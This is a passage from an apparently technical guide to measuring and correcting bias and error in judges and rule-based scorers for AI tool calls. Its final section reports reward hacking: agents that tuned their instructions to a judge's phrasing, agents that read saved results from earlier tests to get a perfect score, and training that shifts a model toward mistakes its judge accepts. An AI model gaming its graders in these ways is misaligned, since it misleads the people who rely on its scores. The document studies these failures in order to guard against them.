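### Tasks with checkable answers

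Researchers can separate deserved preference from bias on mathematics, code and factual questions, because a program can check which answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

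Both figures can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. The first is reassuring for anyone who wants a ranking, but the second is a concern when a judge is used to catch errors.

The 86% could still come from shared mistakes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and measured how much less the judge favoured the replacement. The last column below gives that difference, which is what remains as self-preference:

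| Judge and task | Wrong or worse answers | Preference for its own | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 73 | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 45 | 25.8% | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 107 | 29.6% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

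Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The last row shows a repeat of part of the 2024 work on summaries, with GPT-5 used to decide which summary was worse. In that repeat, GPT-4 favoured other models' worse summaries more than it favoured its own.

On factual questions, however, seven of the 11 judges still significantly favoured their own answers, and the excess tended to be greater for larger models. The control is also limited because it removes family preference as well when the replacement comes from a model closely related to the judge.

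*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closer to how people grade tool calls, because its judges answer yes or no to one criterion at a time. In the coding part, each criterion is a unit test, and the judge decides whether a program would pass it. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, and for Qwen 3 235B it didn't differ significantly from 1.

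GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio can be very large even when both rates are small. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after controlling for difficulty and the judge's quality, but it is hard to rule out that GPT-5 made the same mistake as both writer and judge. If it misunderstood a problem when writing the program, it may well misunderstand it again when predicting the test result.

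They also found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when judges graded answers one at a time. More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results against their control, and Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction on instruction-following tasks.

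### Family resemblance

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated family preference by never letting a judge grade its own output. Four families each supplied a judge and a different model to answer 194 prompts, and every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. These are the average shares of support:

| Answers by | From the judge of the same family | From the other three judges | Difference in points |
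|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

The average difference is 6.7 points. The Yi judge gave its own family slightly less than half of the support, but Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them even less. Looking only at the Yi judge would miss this bias, because its ratings also depend on the quality of the answers, an effect that comparing judges on the same answers removes.

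Familiarity accounts for much of this difference. On average, the judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token in an answer from a model in its own family as to a token in an answer from an unrelated model. Including that probability in the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that familiarity causes the effect.

Other studies disagree about whether judges favour models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and the average deviation of the other judges, and found no significant preference for any of three families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly lenient towards their own families after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. A family preference of a few points therefore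 seems plausible for some panels of judges, but it can't be assumed for any particular panel.

### Model-written text, length and order

The preference for model-written over human-written text can be much larger. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between a person's description of a product, paper or film and a model's description of the same item. People did the same task as a baseline. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%. Models favoured their own descriptions by only 1.9 points beyond this shared taste, which isn't statistically significant. The analysis would very probably have detected a difference of five points, but might have missed one of two points.

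If all judges favour any model's text over human writing, that bias mostly cancels out when they compare only models, but it matters when they compare an assistant's replies with those of human staff.

Model judges can also favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and had GPT-4 put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the later GPT-4-Turbo also preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

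Newer results vary by judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of its four judges, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a correction tuned to one company's models may not work for another's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that changing the style of the answers can reduce self-preference, which it measured against the verdicts of three neutral judges.

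When a judge compares two answers, their order can matter more than who or what wrote them. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed 55.4% of the verdicts. Random guessing would change only half, so the judges must have been systematically influenced by position. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, but this also discards any real preference on those pairs.

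The order in which answers are shown can also create the appearance of self-preference or hide it. In Żatuchin's data, Llama 3.1 70B appeared to disfavour its own product descriptions by 19.5 points. However, position decided the verdict in 72% of those cases, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. In the cases where the verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped, the model favoured its own descriptions by 1.9 points.

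### What is left to prefer in a tool call

If three models all write `book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", date="2026-12-12", time="19:00", party_size=4)`, the calls are identical, and a judge has no basis for favouring one model. Style can affect the judgement only where correct calls can differ, which is in free text such as `notes`, optional arguments, the order and number of calls, and the reply to the user. Shared mistakes are as much a problem in tool calls as in prose, because a model and a judge can misread a date in the same way even when the answer contains no prose.

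Direct evidence on tool calls is thin. *Beyond the Surface* listed agent tasks as an open question in 2025, and the only direct measurement seems to be a check by Verma and colleagues. They took GPT-5.4's scores as a judge and subtracted those of their rule-based scorer, so a positive number means that GPT-5.4 was more generous than the rules:

| Score | GPT-5.4's own calls | Calls by the other four models (lowest to highest) |
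|---|---|---|
| Tools | −0.026 | −0.080 to +0.040 |
| Arguments | −0.019 | +0.052 to +0.096 |
| Order | **+0.172** | −0.066 to +0.008 |
| Coverage | −0.077 | −0.018 to +0.009 |
| Mean of the four | +0.012 | −0.024 to +0.034 |

Overall, GPT-5.4 judged its own calls as it judged other models' calls. It judged its own more strictly than any other model's on arguments and coverage, but far more leniently on order. Verma and colleagues say they can't rule out a real bias on order. The result is correlational, and nobody can rerun it exactly because GPT-5.4 was a preview version without a fixed version number.

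The scorer may be responsible for the +0.172. It compares calls position by position, so one extra call at the start shifts all the others. Suppose a model checks Luigi's opening hours before it looks up the hotel, looks up the restaurant and books the taxi. The order is sensible, but no call is in its reference position, so the order score is 0. A judge that gives the order full marks scores it a whole point higher than the scorer does. If this happened in about one sequence in six, it would produce the entire +0.172.

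GPT-5.4 probably has habits that the scorer's rules penalise. On easy requests, the scorer gave it 82.0%, the lowest of the five models and below the 83.5% of SmolLM3-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be worse at easy requests than such a small model.

If so, an unrelated judge should judge GPT-5.4's order just as generously. Verma and colleagues used a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and found nothing unusual in its overall treatment of GPT-5.4, but they give no separate figure for order. GPT-OSS-120B also comes from OpenAI, so its verdicts can't rule out family preference. Verma and colleagues have released every judge's verdicts, and calculating the same table for Claude or QwQ would take little work.

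### When a model wrote the reference

A tree check has no taste, but its reference may come from a model that does. Suppose that GPT-4 writes the references for a weather tool and habitually includes the default unit:

`get_weather(city="San Francisco, CA", units="metric")`

A model from another family writes `get_weather(city="San Francisco")`, which returns the same forecast. The Berkeley checker rejects this call unless the accepted values allow for both differences. Models in GPT-4's family are more likely to write the call as GPT-4 does in both respects, and so to pass.

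To see how large the effect can be, suppose two models each choose the right tool and values for 90% of 1,000 requests. For 200 of these, the reference includes an unnecessary default that the checker treats as required. Model A, which is related to the model that wrote the reference, includes that default 90% of the time, while model B includes it 30% of the time.

| | 800 ordinary requests | 200 with the default | Score |
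|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 pass | 200 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 162 pass | 88.2% |
| Model B | 720 pass | 200 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 54 pass | 77.4% |

The 10.8-point gap comes entirely from habit. It would be the same on every run, so the reproducibility of a deterministic scorer is no reassurance here.

No study seems to have measured this by using references from different authors for the same requests. AgentJudgeBench, whose references come from a pipeline of language models, offers a partial estimate. Of 186,654 calls, only 0.83% had all of the reference's arguments plus extra ones. Giving all of these full marks would raise the average argument score by about half a point. This estimate excludes calls that omit an unnecessary argument. Those get 0 under the same rules, and nobody has counted them.

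The simplest safeguard is to have a person review the optional arguments and text values in model-written references. Another is to have models from two families write references for the same requests. If the ranking depends on which set the checker uses, the habits of the models that wrote the references are influencing it. A model judge that is given the reference can accept calls that differ from it in these ways, but only if its prompt says that other calls may also be correct.

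### A test for tool calls

The following procedure would measure self-preference on tool calls directly:

```
collect calls from several models, at least two per family
label every call by fixed rules; have people check differences
    in order, optional arguments and free text
remove model names, reasoning and replies to the user
print all calls in one format, with arguments in schema order
for each request, keep calls that have the same label
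    but are not identical
have one judge per model grade every call, one call at a time
```

Grading calls one at a time removes order-of-presentation bias. The human check matters because an accurate judge would look biased if the rules penalised one model's habits, as may have happened to GPT-5.4. Identical calls can't reveal a preference, but they can be used to measure how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance.

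The most informative calls are the wrong ones. Suppose that three models judge one another's wrong calls and accept these shares:

| | Calls by A | Calls by B | Calls by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | **30%** | 18% | 20% |
| Judge B | 22% | **20%** | 16% |
| Judge C | 24% | 16% | **26%** |

Żatuchin's model for such a table also works here. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be the share of author *i*'s wrong calls that judge *j* accepts. Then

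*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *μ* is a baseline, *a*ᵢ reflects how hard the author's mistakes are to detect, *b*ⱼ is the judge's leniency, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The term *γ* applies only when a judge grades its own calls. In a complete table, *γ* is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells, here 25.3% − 19.3% = 6 points. A second term of the same kind, for cells where judge and author are different models from one family, separates family preference from self-preference.

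One can test whether the 6 points could be due to chance by reassigning the judges to the authors in every possible way and counting how often *γ* is at least as large. Three models allow only 6 assignments, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/6. Four models allow 24, which lowers it to 1/24, so a test at the usual 5% level needs at least four models.

Adding models also helps more than adding trials. Żatuchin estimates that, for product, paper and film descriptions, a study with five models and 3,000 trials per cell has an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point preference, while one with eight models and 200 trials per cell has an 86% chance. The first design needs 75,000 verdicts and the second 12,800. Tool calls may be more or less noisy than descriptions, so a small pilot should come first.

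Strong models make few wrong calls. A model that is right 90% of the time has to answer 2,000 requests to produce 200 wrong calls, and fewer will remain after matching by request. Editing correct calls, for example by changing a date, would produce more wrong ones, but an edited call is no longer entirely the model's own output and may be more or less familiar to the judge.

The matching should also pair answers with similar mistakes, such as two wrong dates, because a judge may overlook a wrong date more easily than a wrong tool. If both authors wrote the same wrong date but worded an optional note differently, the mistake would affect both verdicts equally, and any difference between them would have to come from the judge's reaction to the wording.

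After measuring a baseline with this stripped-down version, a developer can restore the removed parts one at a time, first the replies to the user, then the reasoning, and finally the model names. If *γ* rises only when the replies are restored, the developer can keep the same judge for the calls and use a different one for the replies.

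## Setting up a scoring procedure and correcting its error

Rules and judges fail on different calls, so a scoring procedure can use each where it rarely fails. Some verdicts will still be wrong, but if people label a random sample of the verdicts, a developer can estimate how often the procedure errs and correct the score.

### The procedure in order

```
1. write down what counts as success, with rulings on disputable cases
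2. extract the call and test it against the schema
       unreadable or invalid                   -> reject, record why
3. compare it with the reference by rules
       everything matches                      -> accept
       a date, amount or identifier is wrong   -> reject
4. run it in a simulator, if there is one
       state as expected                       -> accept
       harmful or missing change               -> reject
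5. send what is still undecided to a judge
6. have people label a random sample of all the verdicts
```

The definition in step 1 should be written before anyone reads a model's output. For the booking at Luigi's, it has to specify whether "4" is acceptable as text rather than a number, and whether the booking should mention the birthday. Someone who decides this after reading outputs may favour the models they read first.

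Step 2 needs its own line in the results, so that format errors are counted separately from content errors. In the conversations that *Notation Matters* tested, a call that could not be parsed triggered another round of reasoning, so one failure could affect everything after it.

*SearchArt* trains models to search the web and scores their answers in a similar order. In *SearchArt* (2026), the rules can accept an answer or call it inconclusive, and a judge decides every inconclusive case. Tool calls benefit from a third outcome, outright rejection, because a wrong date is certainly wrong and a judge might miss it. The six bookings then go as follows:

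| | Step that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: arguments in another order | Rules | Accept |
| B: `party_size="4"` | Schema | Reject, unless step 1 allows it |
| C: `restaurant="Luigis"` | Simulator, if its search works like the real one, otherwise the judge | Depends on the search |
| D: `notes="birthday"` added | Judge | Accept, if step 1 welcomes the note |
| E: `date="2026-12-21"` | Rules | Reject |
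| F: the call made twice | Simulator | Reject, because it shows two bookings |

Adding a judge after a tree check reduces the number of correct calls rejected but increases the number of wrong calls accepted. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 calls are correct, and that the tree check accepts 85% of the correct calls and 1% of the wrong ones. The judge then scores the remaining 234 calls, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

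| | Correct calls rejected | Wrong calls accepted | Score (true rate 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree check alone | 135 | 1 | 76.6% |
| Tree check, then judge | 27 | 21 | 89.4% |

The second score is nearly right partly because the two errors almost cancel. They wouldn't for a weaker model, since the same graders would give a model that is right 60% of the time a score of 66.5%. Rejecting calls with wrong dates or amounts by rule, before they reach the judge, reduces false acceptances.

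The choice between rules and a judge usually depends on how many answers are valid. Wu and colleagues scored 3,319 arithmetic problems by exact match, since each has only one correct answer, and used a judge for open-ended descriptions. MLflow users can get both kinds of grading from one component by running its exact mode first and then its fuzzy mode on the calls that fail.

Where a false acceptance does far more harm than a false rejection, as with a tool that transfers money, the judge should also examine the calls that the rules accept, and a call should pass only if both accept it. A test that runs after every change to a program needs to be fast, so it can use the rules alone, and the judge can be saved for the weekly comparison.

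### Which verdicts people should label

The sample has to include accepted and rejected calls. A simple random sample of 200 verdicts does this automatically, but rejections may be scarce in it. Labelling the same number from each group fixes that, as long as the calculation then weights the labels. Suppose that a procedure accepted 800 of 1,000 calls and people label 100 from each group:

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Each label represents |
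|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted calls | 91 | 9 | 8 calls |
| 100 rejected calls | 19 | 81 | 2 calls |

Sensitivity, the share of correct calls that the procedure accepts, is (91 × 8) / (91 × 8 + 19 × 2) = 95%. Specificity, the share of wrong calls that it rejects, is (81 × 2) / (81 × 2 + 9 × 8) = 69%. Without the weights, the results would be 83% and 90%, and the procedure would seem more likely to reject a correct call than to accept a wrong one, when the reverse is true.

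Labelling only difficult cases gives a biased estimate of a judge's accuracy. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures cheating by models on machine-learning tasks, used two judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled 31 runs, mostly hard cases or ones where the judges disagreed. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 usable cases, or 76%, which the paper rightly does not report as the judges' accuracy. People disagreed with both judges in 5 of the 23 cases where the judges agreed, so agreement between two judges cannot replace human labels.

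The labels used to measure the error also have to be different from the ones used to improve the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt tuned on 15 directories of code reached 80% agreement with people on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Correcting the score

The measured score counts correct calls that the procedure accepted and wrong calls that it accepted by mistake:

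measured = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It works equally well for a tree check or for a procedure with several steps. An invented case shows how much it can matter:

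| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 80% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Calculation | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| Corrected score | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The ranking reverses. Out of 1,000 calls from each model, the procedure accepts 731 correct calls and 69 wrong ones from X, and 748 correct calls and 32 wrong ones from Y. X has the higher uncorrected score only because the procedure accepts more of its wrong calls. This could happen if X tends to write plausible but wrong dates while Y picks the wrong tool, which is easier to notice.

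The raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected calls cancel out when the true rate of correct calls is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 86% for the rates of model X. It is 6% for the tree check that accepts 85% of correct calls and 1% of wrong ones, so its raw score is too low for practically every model.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result. With X's rates, it would correct a measured score of 97% to 103%. When this happens, either chance has affected the sample or the rates come from calls unlike the ones being scored.

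### The uncertainty from a small sample

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Let *p* be the measured score on *n* calls, *θ* the corrected score, *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ correct calls, and *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ wrong calls. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

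More calls for the judge shrink only the first term. The denominator enlarges everything, and for X it multiplies the variance by 2.4.

Prediction-powered inference instead measures how much the judge overcounts on the labelled calls and subtracts that from the score, so it doesn't need estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the judge accepts 160 of X's 200 labelled calls and people accept 154, it overcounts by 3 points, and the 80% becomes 77%. A tuned version, PPI++, chooses the weight given to the judge that minimizes the variance.

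Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formulas and the one above give these 95% margins when a judge grades 1,000 calls per model and people label another 200 at random:

| Method | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±5.8 points | ±5.7 |
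| Sensitivity and specificity | ±7.3 | ±5.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 | ±4.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 | ±3.9 |

For X, the sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and using the labels alone. None of the methods can confirm that Y is better by 1.8 points. Narrowing the margin on the difference to 1.8 points would take about 4,000 labels per model with labels alone, 3,500 with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 1,800 with PPI++, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of calls. (Testing both models on the same requests would reduce these numbers somewhat.)

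Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% in the most favourable case. When the model being scored is right 90% of the time, their formula requires about 93%. They tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

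They still prefer the older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because it works even when the share of correct calls changes. It requires only that the judge accept correct calls and reject wrong ones at the same rates as before. Prediction-powered inference needs labelled calls that resemble the test calls, so a sample labelled last year on easy requests would bias its estimate.

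That condition can fail when a developer reuses one model's rates for another. Using the average specificity of 0.775 for both X and Y gives corrected scores of 79.3% and 76.6%. The order is wrong again, and the false gap has grown from 2 points to 2.8.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a worse case on biology exam questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the raw verdicts and 33 points behind after both models were corrected with shared rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. For Gemma's answers, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09, where 0 means that the verdicts carry no information. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, with an interval,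 and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

The margins above also assume that calls are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two review comments made the same point, handled related cases by resampling. It estimated the judge's sensitivity (61/70) and specificity (91/94) from 164 labelled pairs. It then redrew whole papers and both rates 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the corrected results. For the Berkeley conversations, the same method would redraw the 200 scenarios rather than the 800 conversations, because each scenario appears in four versions.

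### Cost per thousand items

Prices change often, so this comparison uses illustrative round figures of $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words), $10 per million output tokens, and $60 per hour for a qualified person.

| Grader | Assumed work per item | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Tree check | A fraction of a second of computing | Close to nothing |
| Judge, single call | 1,500 tokens in, 200 out | $5 |
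| Judge, single call, five votes | Five times as much | $25 |
| Judge, long conversation | 20,000 tokens in, 500 out | $45 |
| Person, single call | 1 minute | $1,000 |
| Person, conversation | 10.8 minutes, as in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues | $10,800 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, the judge grades 234 for a little over a dollar, while 200 human labels cost $200. A judge ten times as expensive would still cost much less than the labels, so cutting the judge's price saves little. An end-state check costs little to run, but someone has to build and maintain the simulator.

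Training needs many more verdicts. *Reasoning through Exploration* started with nearly 89,000 requests, held back 5% for validation, and trained on the rest, with eight attempts at each request and five passes through the data. That takes about 3.4 million verdicts, which would cost about $17,000 at $5 per thousand. The paper used a tree check, which costs almost nothing.

### Retired judges and old scores

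A score from a judge is reproducible only while the judge exists. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns from November 2026 give these dates for models that appear as judges in the studies above:

| Judge | Example of use | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version (`gpt-4-0314`) | ToolAlpaca used GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, second version (`gpt-4-0613`) | ToolAlpaca used GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 |
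| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | StableToolBench used GPT-4 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | *UniACE*, as an alternative | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, later versions | Treviño and colleagues used GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chong and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |

The two models due to shut down on 23 October no longer appear in the November list. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. A scoring program can check for upcoming shutdowns automatically, because OpenAI's API can report a model's shutdown date.

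A dated version name such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` protects against silent changes to the model, but the provider can still retire it. A stored copy of an open-weight model protects against both.

Even a fixed version of a judge model can give different verdicts on the same attempt. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using models in simulated environments, had three judges grade 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict in 95.5% of pairs of gradings. The reward flipped at a rate of 9.2% for GPT-5.1, and 18.0% and 23.7% for the other two judges. Preserving a published score exactly therefore requires storing the verdicts.

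The stored record should contain the model's raw output, the schema and reference, the judge's prompt, settings and full reply, and the version of every program involved. Developers should keep this record in their own files because hosted platforms can close. OpenAI, for example, made existing evaluations on its Evals platform read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the platform to close on 30 November.

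A developer who keeps the raw outputs can rescore old results after correcting the references or changing the judge. The human labels also remain valid, because they describe the calls, not the judge. The developer can therefore run the new judge on the labelled calls to measure its sensitivity and specificity without any new human work. It is best to do this while the old judge is still available, so that both can grade the same outputs and the developer can tell a change in the judge from a change in the models.

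### When the score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same request several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader's mistakes therefore change how the model behaves.

A common training method compares each reward with the average of its group and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Suppose a model books the table at Luigi's eight times, six times exactly as in the reference and twice with the birthday note. The Berkeley tree check gives the six a reward of 1 and the two a reward of 0. These rewards become +0.58 for the plain bookings and −1.73 for the ones with the note. Training therefore teaches the model to leave the note out, because the check rewards copying the reference, including its omissions.

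If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the request. Partial credit avoids this but opens shortcuts. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses this reward, which can't fall below 0:

0.2 × format + 0.3 × names + 0.5 × arguments − 0.1 × extra calls.

If "arguments" is the share of the reference's arguments that match, the booking on the wrong date earns 0.875 and the double booking 0.9. In a group without a fully correct attempt, training would then favour booking two tables. The paper uses the same function to evaluate the trained models, so its evaluation would have the same flaw.

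Other researchers have designed scoring rules that block particular shortcuts to a high score. *MATCH* (2026) gives no credit for arguments attached to the wrong tool. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out that rewarding only the share of reference steps completed encourages needless calls, so it subtracts a penalty for them. *EnvFactory* (2026) bases its score on the match to the reference, the final state of the database, and a penalty for long sequences.

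**Judges.** A judge can reward the birthday note, but it can also reward a confident "Your table is booked" when there is no booking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that improve their own instructions to raise a judge's score. One edit added nothing of substance but suited the judge's phrasing, and the score rose. (Deterministic scoring isn't immune to cheating either. Agents with access to files found saved results from earlier tests and scored 47 out of 47, while the same instructions scored 68.1% when the files were out of reach.)

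*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used a judge to give a bonus to answers that had passed a rule-based check. The bonus generally raised the quality score, which came from the same judge prompt. The paper's own method, which needs no judge, did better on 10 of 11 measures for one model and 7 of 11 for another. The paper tested written instructions, not tool calls, but evaluating a model with the same judge prompt used to train it carries the same risk in both cases.

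A judge can give steadier rewards when its scoring is more structured. *CM2* (2026) replaces one overall score with a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn of a conversation, and *AWPO* (2025) gives the judge a reference line of reasoning and six fixed grades. Under both methods, the model being trained still has an incentive to persuade the judge. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer screens, describes keeping a judge reliable under prolonged training as an unsolved problem.

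*Agent World Model* provides the most direct test, training models of several sizes with three kinds of reward. A judge that read only the record of the attempt gave the weakest results. Code that compared the database before and after the attempt did better, although faults in the simulated environments made it reject some good attempts. A judge that received both the record and the code's list of database changes gave the best results. This supports combining code with a model judge, at least where a simulator exists.

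Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, combined a judge's or rule's verdict on the answer with the share of reference tools that the model found and used. They tried two ways of weighing these and other rewards against each other:

| | Reference tools covered, ToolBench | Tasks completed, ToolBench | Tasks completed, API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 31.9% | 20% |
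| Rewards added up, then compared within the group | 46.5% | 47.0% | 14% |
| Each reward compared separately | 42.5% | 49.7% | 24% |

The model trained on the sum covered more of the reference tools but completed fewer tasks. The difference on API-Bank is only five tasks out of 50, so the experiment needs repeating. The reward for good planning also had to depend on whether the task succeeded. When Yue and colleagues gave it regardless, completion on ToolBench fell from 49.7% to 40.6%.

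Training also invalidates the error rates a developer measured for the judge beforehand. Suppose model X trains against its judge and makes as many mistakes as before, but shifts toward mistakes the judge accepts, so that the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The model's measured score rises from 80% to 86.9%. Correcting that score with the old error rates gives 87.6%, although the true rate is still 76.9%. People therefore have to label new outputs after training, and the final evaluation should use a grader that was not used for the reward.

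*Reasoning through Exploration* illustrates the difference. Training with a tree check raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the Berkeley single-turn requests from 78.2% to 84.9%. Much of the scoring there also uses a tree check, so part of the gain may be better imitation of reference answers. On the conversations, which the leaderboard scores by end state, the same model rose from 15.8% to 56.3%, a gain that is much harder to explain by imitation.
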